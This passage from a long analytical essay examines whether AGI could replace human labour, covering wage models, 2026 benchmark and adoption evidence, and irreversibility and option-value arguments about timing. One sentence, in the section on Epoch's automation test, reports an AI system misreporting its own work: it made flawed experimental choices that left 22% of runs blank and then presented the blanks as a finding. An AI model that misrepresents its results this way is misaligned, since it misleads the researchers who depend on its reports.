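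The remaining reason is that people, unlike horses, own the machines that could replace them, and the owners will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. This helps workers only if they own some of the machines or the owners want what workers can offer. The remaining jobs for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse. There may be many more jobs that require a human, but *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law ensures enough of them for everyone who wants one.

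The comparison with horses is also too pessimistic about people, for a reason Tabarrok does not mention. The price of hay in the United States halved between 1910 and 1930, but tractors did not lower the cost of a horse's stable, its vet or the farmer's time. AI could lower the cost of nearly everything a person needs, so low pay could buy more than the comparison suggests, except where something scarce, such as land, sets the price.

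### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo's more hopeful result is that total wages cannot be lower after AGI than before it. To prove this, he imagines moving 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, to a zone without AGI, where they produce things in the old way. With constant returns to scale, they make 1% of what the whole workforce used to make. The AGI economy loses what they were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the zone gained more than the AGI economy lost, the move would increase total output, but competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can. These people must therefore already earn at least what they would make in the zone, which means the whole workforce must earn at least what it used to make.

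This works only if the zone needs nothing that the AGI economy also wants. People in the zone would need land and energy, and once these were scarce, they would have to bid against AGI for them. Restrepo admits that the proof then fails. He expects limited damage because AGI would also help expand the supply of such resources. He also shows that wages and land income combined still could not fall, though this is less reassuring for people who own no land.

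The economists Benzell and Fradkin raise the same problem in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper. Benzell compares the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and make a living from the wood, but a powerful AI might take the wood first. They add that investors might stop paying for the training and equipment that make people productive, because AI would offer a better return. Even so, Benzell thinks there is about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. He also thinks there is a more than 90% chance that the labour share will have fallen a long way.

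### Why the two models disagree about wages

The proof has another limitation, which explains most of the apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh. The economy that Restrepo calls pre-AGI has no compute, so machines can do nothing and workers receive all output. This corresponds to the top row of the table above, where the wage is 1.0, the same as after full automation. So on Restrepo's comparison, wages do not fall in Korinek and Suh's model either.

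Korinek and Suh's simulations instead start with machines doing about 61% of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per worker, and a labour share of 66%, much as in a rich country today. Workers earn a premium because capital is plentiful and they are still needed for the tasks it can't do, so full automation removes that premium.

The no-AGI zone does not protect against that loss. To keep producing as they do now, people moving into the zone would have to take their machines with them, and those machines would have earned more in the AGI economy. Repeating Restrepo's reasoning from this starting point shows only that wages and machine income combined do not fall. In the table, for example, total income per worker rises from 7.2 to 11 between 70% and full automation, but wages fall from 4.7 to 1 as capital income rises from 2.5 to 10.

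In Restrepo's account of the transition, the path of wages depends on what holds automation back. If it is a shortage of compute, total wages rise throughout, assuming also that more compute in one part of the economy makes labour more valuable elsewhere. If it is the software, each breakthrough can make wages jump up or down. When machines learn the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, that group's pay always drops.

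Korinek and Suh's starting point therefore deserves more weight in predicting what AGI would do to pay, because it resembles today's economy. Restrepo's official discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), reach a similar judgment in *Discussion*. They accept that going from no automation to complete automation would make workers better off, but call a gain for workers "much less assured" when starting from today's partial automation. They cite research by Autor and Thompson, which found that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

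### A falling labour share with rising wages

In the present economy, a falling labour share may be a sign that wages are about to rise, though people often take it as a sign that they are about to fall. The average wage rises if output per worker grows by more than the labour share shrinks. In the table, as automation goes from 50% to 70%, the labour share drops from 91% to 65% and the wage rises by about two fifths.

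Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises average pay. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they study. In the United States, they attribute about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. The US estimate is the most reliable because it uses 66 years of data, while the other eleven countries are covered by a single estimate with a wide margin of error.

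In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), pay also rises while labour's share of income falls, as long as AI complements labour. When AI becomes a perfect substitute, the displacement effect dominates and wages fall.

These results fit Korinek and Suh's model well because they describe the rise in wages before the peak. They suggest that much more automation could raise average wages, but they don't show that automating everything would. In Autor and Kausik's theorem, for a given amount of capital per worker, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero. Autor and Kausik also warn that the gain depends on competition. If the labour share falls because dominant firms use their market power, wages fall too.

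### Scarce land and subsistence wages

Scarce resources make the outlook worse in all of these models. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for a tenth of the economy, wages eventually fall even if there are always some tasks that only humans can do. In the business-as-usual scenario, where wages would otherwise rise for ever, they peak after about ten years, and after twenty-five years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

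Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, makes a fuller argument based on scarcity. An AI that can do any job is in effect a huge addition to the labour force. If factories, roads and power lines do not multiply as fast, each additional worker adds less to production, and wages fall. Capital can eventually catch up, but the supply of land is fixed. If labour, capital and land account for 60%, 30% and 10% of production, wages fall by about 7% each time labour and capital both double, and halve after ten doublings. Better technology can more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks that it may do so for many years after AGI, but that innovation must eventually slow because there are physical limits to productivity.

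When only people worked, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because hunger reduced the number of workers. AI removes this limit because machines could keep working for the price of their electricity. They might also outbid people for farmland.

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. These are personal judgments rather than results of the model. The long-run part of the argument is stronger, but it offers little support for the twenty-year estimate because Barnett also believes that technology is still far from its physical limits. That estimate depends mostly on AGI arriving soon and multiplying much faster than other capital.

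Even if wages fall below subsistence, people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, expect wages to collapse under full automation and most people to be much better off.

### What the models leave out

That hope concerns who would own the machines, which the models barely cover. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it becomes richer when wages collapse. A real family that lives on its pay and owns few shares would fare very differently. In an extension of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital.

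The models also assume competitive markets, in which people earn what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this would hold if the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. The models also leave out unemployment, since they assume wages adjust until everyone has work. In practice, minimum wages, benefits and reluctance would stop people from taking jobs at very low pay, so some of the modelled fall in wages would instead be unemployment.

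Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumption about what people would buy. In his model, people who get richer buy more of everything in the same proportions, but real people shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment as their incomes rise. Some of what they pay for, such as sport, may inherently require humans. This could keep wages higher than Restrepo expects, provided such work remains a large share of spending.

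Restrepo assumes in his model that the supply of compute grows, but somebody has to pay for it. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised AI chips and better software have made up for much of that slowdown. If progress in both slowed, people could keep many jobs for a long time, even with AGI available, because replacing them would cost too much.

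Restrepo ends his paper with the question of ownership but does not try to settle it. Governments could tax income from compute and pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out its returns.

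## How much human work AI does at the end of 2026

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse as machines get close to doing the last tasks that only people can do. How close AI is to that point depends on whether one looks at its abilities, how firms use it, or changes in employment and pay.

A machine may be able to do a task long before firms use it. Before a firm hands over a task, it has to trust the machine, connect it to its other systems, satisfy the law and find that it costs less than staff. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891, but operators were still connecting many American calls nearly half a century later. Firms may also start using a technology before employment changes. If software helps employees work faster, a firm may take on more business or not replace people who leave, so adopting the software need not cause layoffs.

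### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether AI can do a whole piece of paid work unaided. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, and are worth more than $140,000 in total. An AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

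The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the figure at 15.8%, achieved by the AI company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The July attempts show what failure looks like. Fable 5 redrew an engagement ring with a new stone far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was a malformed block. An automated judge would have missed much of this. One that the Center for AI Safety tried passed more than twice as many of the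 newer models' projects as human evaluators did, partly because an agent that struggles to operate design software also struggles to check work done in it.

Long projects were no safer from AI than short ones. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

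OpenAI's GDPval test includes more office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and estate agents, and experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's. In an update to the original results, the best model did at least as well as the human in roughly 74% of comparisons. More recent scores rank models against one another, so they don't show how well AI does compared with people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points, on a scale that fixes the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about four in five comparisons with DeepSeek. Newer models don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor on an earlier version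 of the test, where it took roughly half as many steps per task.

In both tests, somebody has already done part of an employee's job by deciding what needs doing and gathering the files. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, using the standards it applies to staff, to get closer to a real job. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented the blanks as a finding about the models. But Fable 5.1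 had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. If other tasks follow this pattern, a model could improve for years without replacing anyone and then replace people at several tasks in quick succession.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 judgments by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI was mostly improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Such broad, steady improvement should give workers more warning, but it also makes neighbouring occupations less likely to stay out of AI's reach. The sample contains only tasks that a language model could in principle address, so it cannot show whether AI is improving in the same way at other tasks.

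### AI research at OpenAI

AI companies hand over more of their own work to AI than most employers do, and OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

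Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The rise understates agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to pick tasks that agents are good at.

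People still help with much of the work that AI agents complete successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, citing data released in September, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did little high-level planning. Even so, the median researcher told OpenAI they would rather give up 40% of their team's headcount than lose the agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

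### Physical work and robots

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. Robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, and at a price few employers would pay. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even under highly controlled conditions.

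Robots are competitive with human workers on cost for 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Each year, they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. At that pace, it would take about 34 years to halve the physical work they still can't do.

These trends are only moderate evidence against Korinek's assumption that capable robots will follow soon after AGI, because they come from decades when engineers had no general AI to control a robot or help design one. In a simulated test of robot control called RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, so at least the software may now be advancing faster than the old trend. But a simulation leaves out the cost of motors, maintenance and accidents, and cost is currently the larger obstacle.

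Anthropic estimates that language models and robots together can do tasks that fill about 80% of American working time. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. The figure resembles Khosla's threshold for transformative AI and has the same weakness of measuring AI against the jobs that exist now. It also includes tasks that robots can do only in a tidy laboratory, at many times the cost of a person.

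### What firms use AI for

Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Businesses have taken up AI more slowly. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

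In March 2026 Anthropic published a study comparing what AI can do with what people use it for. Its economists took the tasks listed for around 800 American occupations and compared those a language model could in theory do with those that appeared in real use of Claude. In computing and mathematical jobs the theoretical share was 94% and the observed share about 33%, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils AI Exposure Index, Putting Programmers at Highest Automation Risk*. Some of the gap is an artefact, because the data leave out work done with other companies' models, as The Decoder points out. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers attribute the rest to legal constraints, the limits of the models, missing software and the need for people to check the results, and that they expect the lag to be temporary.

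Most of this use seems to be augmentation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, which drew on a sample from two million conversations, AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. The sample is slightly biased because every conversation involves a person, so it would miss work such as an agent processing invoices overnight.

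### Jobs and pay

So far, AI's effect on employment is small enough that economists disagree about whether it exists. Anthropic's March study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and found early warning signs only among young workers.

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small fraction of all layoffs, since American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count is also a doubtful measure, because a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and layoff counts don't include people whom firms never hired.

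If firms stopped hiring, young people would notice first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the American payroll company ADP to compare occupations before and after generative AI became widely used. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall, and pay hardly changed.

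Sceptics reply that interest rates rose and a hiring boom in technology ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The researchers had already allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, and they found the same pattern when they left out technology companies. But firms under pressure may still have cut junior posts in these occupations first, for reasons unrelated to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets*, found no effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average changes of more than 1% in earnings or hours. However, their data end in 2024, before agents could complete whole projects.

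Even if the American finding is right, it shows that workers were displaced from some occupations, not that they had no other work to turn to. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators generally found other jobs. Counting jobs in occupations exposed to AI can't show whether AI is different. That would require following the 23-year-olds who did not become programmers to see what they did instead.

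### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI has gone furthest into work that people regarded as their own. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

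Mathematicians thought their prospects had worsened even before the November results. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. These answers reflect expectations, not job losses, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. But almost all of them responded before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey may understate how worried they have been since then.

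Some of the work that remains for people is verifying, simplifying and clarifying what AI produces. Khanna, Putterman and Song did this for a paper that gives a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Verification may not remain human work for long. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes a system of roughly 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting the known proof so that a computer could check every step. Mathematicians still choose which questions are worth asking, explain the answers to one another and teach students. Universities already pay for much of this work, so a department could keep its staff after machines took over proving theorems. It might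 also decide it needed fewer of them, and nobody has data on this yet.

Mathematics is also an unusually easy field for AI to enter. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can practise with reliable feedback, and there are no clients to reassure or licences to obtain. Hardly any other occupation combines these advantages. Progress in mathematics therefore shows how fast AI can move without such obstacles, but not that nursing or management will follow at the same speed.

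### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags behind invention by decades.

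They also doubt that AI's abilities are as broad as the test scores suggest, and see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Epoch's results fit this view, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

The evidence on adoption supports Kapoor and colleagues for the present. A quarter of firms use AI, years after the public took it up, so organisations are a large part of the delay. The implications for universal labour-replacing AI are less clear. An obstacle that slows the replacement of workers doesn't create any work that only people can do, and a hospital that takes fifteen years to reorganise still reorganises in the end. Kapoor and colleagues call bottlenecks "only the *starting point*" of analysis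 and want to find out how drug testing could be made faster, which assumes that at least some bottlenecks can be removed. Competition could remove others if new firms without human departments undercut older firms that have them.

Their argument weakens any forecast of sudden mass unemployment, and the delay gives people time to retrain and governments time to act. The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work would matter more if it lasted. If AI could never learn to judge open-ended work, a large area of work would remain for people, however efficient organisations became. But the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, on design and animation projects that need a human to grade them by eye, which is a reason to doubt that the gap will last.

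### How to recognise a universal technology

These figures cannot show whether AI could replace human labour in general or is a broad technology like electricity, which changed nearly every occupation but left people with plenty to do. Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would cover only 240 projects fixed in advance.

Wages are not a reliable sign either, because in Korinek and Suh's model they can rise as the economy approaches full automation or collapse without full automation.

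It is more telling to look at who does new work when it appears. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) describes this as a contest between the expansion of AI's abilities and the expansion of human comparative advantage. With earlier technology, people had new occupations to themselves for decades. If AI is similar, people will still do most of the work, for decent pay, in occupations that first appear in the late 2020s ten years after they appear. If AI is universal, machines will take over each new occupation soon after it appears, at lower cost, and the time this takes will keep shrinking in both physical and desk work.

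OpenAI's figures include a small early sample of how agents perform on recent kinds of work. Agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring the training runs of large AI models, but only a quarter of the time at writing the code that serves those models to users. A proper test would need new projects every year, drawn from kinds of work that did not exist when the model was trained, with human professionals doing the same projects for comparison.

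## What could not be undone, and what that implies for timing

Premise 3 is that universal labour-replacing AI would be impossible or prohibitively costly to undo. An obvious objection is that if all successful automation is permanent, permanence can't be what sets this case apart. No country that adopted the power loom went back to weaving its cloth by hand, yet hardly anyone thinks the public should therefore have voted on the loom.

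The objection is right that permanence alone proves little. In one sense, every decision is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a couple who go to Greece in July and can never spend that July anywhere else. "Irreversible" is more useful as a measure of how hard it is to restore what was there before. People can replant a forest at some expense, but they can't bring back someone who died of air pollution. To justify special precautions, an irreversible change must also be seriously harmful, which is why, as Sunstein points out, people don't take such precautions against losing a wisdom tooth.

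So the argument has to show that if universal AI turned out badly, changing course would be much harder than it was after earlier automation. Warnings about AI can be vague on this point. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) repeats a warning that AI smarter than people would at minimum "completely and irrevocably upend society". "Irrevocably" could mean that people couldn't forget how to build it, couldn't manage without it, or couldn't make anyone turn it off.

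### Knowledge

An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in files that cost very little to copy. A company that holds the only copy can delete it, but once outsiders have copies, nobody can be sure of finding every one. Training methods also spread, through publications and through staff who change employers, so someone with enough compute could train a similar model even if every copy were deleted.

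Governments have had little success in containing useful knowledge. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) for their company Mechanize, gives the example of Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century but did not stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Suppressing an invention may not work for long either, because other people may invent it independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. The essay concludes that full automation is inevitable, but its examples also support the more modest claim that the knowledge would survive a decision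 to stop.

This kind of irreversibility is therefore old, but a copied AI could be put to work more directly than a copied machine design. Someone who smuggled a loom design still had to build the loom and find people to run it, whereas the copied weights of a universal AI would be a trained workforce, ready to start as soon as there were computers to run it on. Those computers would be expensive and hard to hide, and physical work would also require robots. Knowing how to build universal AI wouldn't force anyone to use it, just as people still know how to weave by hand and mostly don't. But because the knowledge would remain, a society's decision against universal AI could never be final, and the society would have to keep renewing it.

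### Dependence

Dependence on a technology comes from using it, and can build up without anyone choosing it. Suppose hospitals hand the reading of scans to AI. In the first year, their radiologists still work there and could take over again. But the hospitals stop hiring trainees, because there is no junior work for them to learn on. After ten years, many of the experienced radiologists have retired and training programmes are closing for lack of students. After forty years, the hospitals would have to recreate a profession that almost nobody alive has practised, with budgets based on the low cost of machines.

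*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives secondary schools as an example. Once schools use language models, it may be impossible to go back, even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

The income people would give up by going back also grows. In the earlier example for Restrepo's model, turning off the compute would cut output by half at first, but by 99% once compute had multiplied. The workers could still produce as much as ever on their own, but by then pensions and hospitals would depend on the larger economy.

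Businesses sometimes reverse automation. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, concluded this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. It could do so fairly easily because it still had cafés, customers and a supply of people who could learn the job. If a whole economy tried to go back after decades of full automation, every employer would be looking for lost skills at the same time.

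Societies already depend on machines, such as tractors, that they could not give up without great hardship. Dependence on universal AI would be new mainly in its extent, since it would reach every occupation, including teaching the skills and repairing the machines. This dependence would be easier to limit than the spread of knowledge. A machine that could do every job could probably teach people to do those jobs too, and a very rich society could pay some of them to stay in practice, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. But governments might be reluctant to keep paying for skills that nobody used.

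### The power to change course

Dependence makes going back difficult for everyone. A different problem arises if going back is practical and most people want it, but they lack the power to make it happen. Whoever controls the machines may prefer to keep them running. If people's political leverage depends on their work, losing the work also weakens their ability to get it back, which is the trap Brynjolfsson describes.

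In the early years of such a change, workers could still strike, and voters could elect a government that taxed or restricted AI companies. As machines took over more jobs, fewer people could cause trouble by refusing to work. Resistance would be most effective at the beginning, when the fewest people would have lost anything.

Handloom weavers could not reverse the change either. But British industry still needed workers, and later generations of them won the vote and legal trade unions. According to Brynjolfsson, the people who lost out from free trade kept enough influence to help bring back tariffs. In both cases the loss of power was partial, and other groups still had leverage. Universal AI might leave hardly anyone who wanted to go back with any leverage.

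Inventions have always been hard to forget, and people have often come to depend on them. The strongest reply to the comparison with handlooms is that no technology has yet made nearly everyone's work unnecessary to those in power. That also means there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one did.

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, so much of the economy and daily life depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

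Government action on universal AI could be especially hard to time because the early effects might be good. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise through much of the transition to full automation before they collapse. A government that used wages as its warning sign would see no reason to act when acting was easiest.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. The alternative is to favour technologies and institutions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. With AI, that might mean keeping some people trained in each essential occupation, or avoiding contracts that tie a public service to one supplier. These measures reduce dependence, but they help people less if they have lost the power to insist on a correction.

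### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between preserving a redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still log it if they later learn that the timber is worth more, but once they log it, they cannot bring it back if they learn that people would have preferred the forest. Logging therefore has an extra cost that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. Claude Henry published the same idea that year in an article on what he called the irreversibility effect.

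An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that building universal labour-replacing AI now has a 0.6 probability of going well, with a gain of 100, and a 0.4 probability of going badly, with a loss of 120. The average result is 60 − 48 = 12, so building looks worthwhile. Now suppose society can wait for one period and learn which outcome to expect, but waiting reduces the gain to 90. It would then build only if the outcome was going to be good, and the average result would be 0.6 × 90 = 54.

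| | Build now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome is permanent, and society learns by waiting | 12 | 54 |
| Society can reverse a bad outcome at a loss of only 10 | 56 | 54 |
| A bad outcome is permanent, and society learns nothing by waiting | 12 | 10.8 |

In the middle row, building now is slightly better because society can try the technology and undo it if necessary. In the last row, waiting achieves nothing, because society faces the same gamble after the delay, with all the payoffs a tenth smaller.

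Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general formula. With *E* for the expected value, it is

option value = *E*[max(build, don't build)] − max(*E*[build], *E*[don't build])

The first term is the value to a society that learns by waiting and can choose the better action in each case, and the second is the value if it learns nothing and has to choose one action for all cases. In the example, the option value is 54 − 10.8 = 43.2, which is the value of avoiding a 40% chance of losing 108. The result does not depend on disliking risk. But as Fisher stresses, the option has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and is still free to build afterwards.

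People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about timing, because they would use different numbers. With the other figures unchanged, building now is better if a bad outcome would cost less than 15 to reverse, if the chance of a good outcome is above about 92%, or if the delay would destroy more than 80% of the gain. An optimist about full automation could believe any of these.

It may also be wrong to put every loss on a single scale. Sunstein observes that people who mourn an extinct species are mourning the loss of something unique, which is different from losing a large sum of money. Some people would feel the same about the end of a society in which most people are needed. Sunstein adds that a unique good need not be infinitely valuable, so this is a reason to be careful with the −120, but it doesn't settle the matter.

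### Learning by waiting or by building

Whether society would learn anything by waiting is disputed. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns as time passes, regardless of how much it uses the technology. In their model, many sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. The best plan is to start with few sectors and add more as time passes without a disaster. Private firms may adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm.

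Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, when the possible damage is large, a technology that could bring faster growth should generally be adopted more slowly. Its potential harm grows with its usefulness, while a short delay loses little of the enormous later benefits.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose a use of AI brings one unit of benefit per period and has a 60% chance of also doing two units of harm per period. Adopting it fully would bring an average loss of 0.2 in the first period. People would then know whether it was harmful, and would drop it if it was or enjoy the benefit for another period if it wasn't. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the chance of that further benefit adds 0.36. The total is then 0.16, so it is worth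 adopting the AI to find out whether it is harmful. If people could not drop it, the total would be −0.38.

So irreversibility is a reason for caution in Gans's model too, though a limited first use can still be worthwhile for what people learn from it. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the example of genetically modified organisms to show that the case for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment provides the information.

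Both assumptions are partly true of universal labour-replacing AI. During a delay, society could see whether young people shut out of automated occupations find other work, whether people keep the new occupations that appear, and whether governments manage to tax and share out the income from AI. But it could not see how owners and governments behave once they need no workers. A trial in one town would not reveal this either, because residents could still vote in a country that needed workers, and could move elsewhere in that country.

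The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can also be worthwhile if things improve in the meantime. Suppose a government used the delay to spread ownership of AI more widely, and this raised the chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.7. Even if society learned nothing else, waiting would then be worth 30.6 in the example, compared with 12 for building now. The last row of the table shows a delay in which nobody did research or reformed anything.

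### The cost of delay

The example assumes that waiting forfeits a tenth of the gain, but the real loss could be much larger. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or some 62 million a year. If full automation led to cures for most causes of death, each year of delay could mean tens of millions more deaths. Those deaths would be irreversible by any definition, and a better-informed decision would come too late for the people who died.

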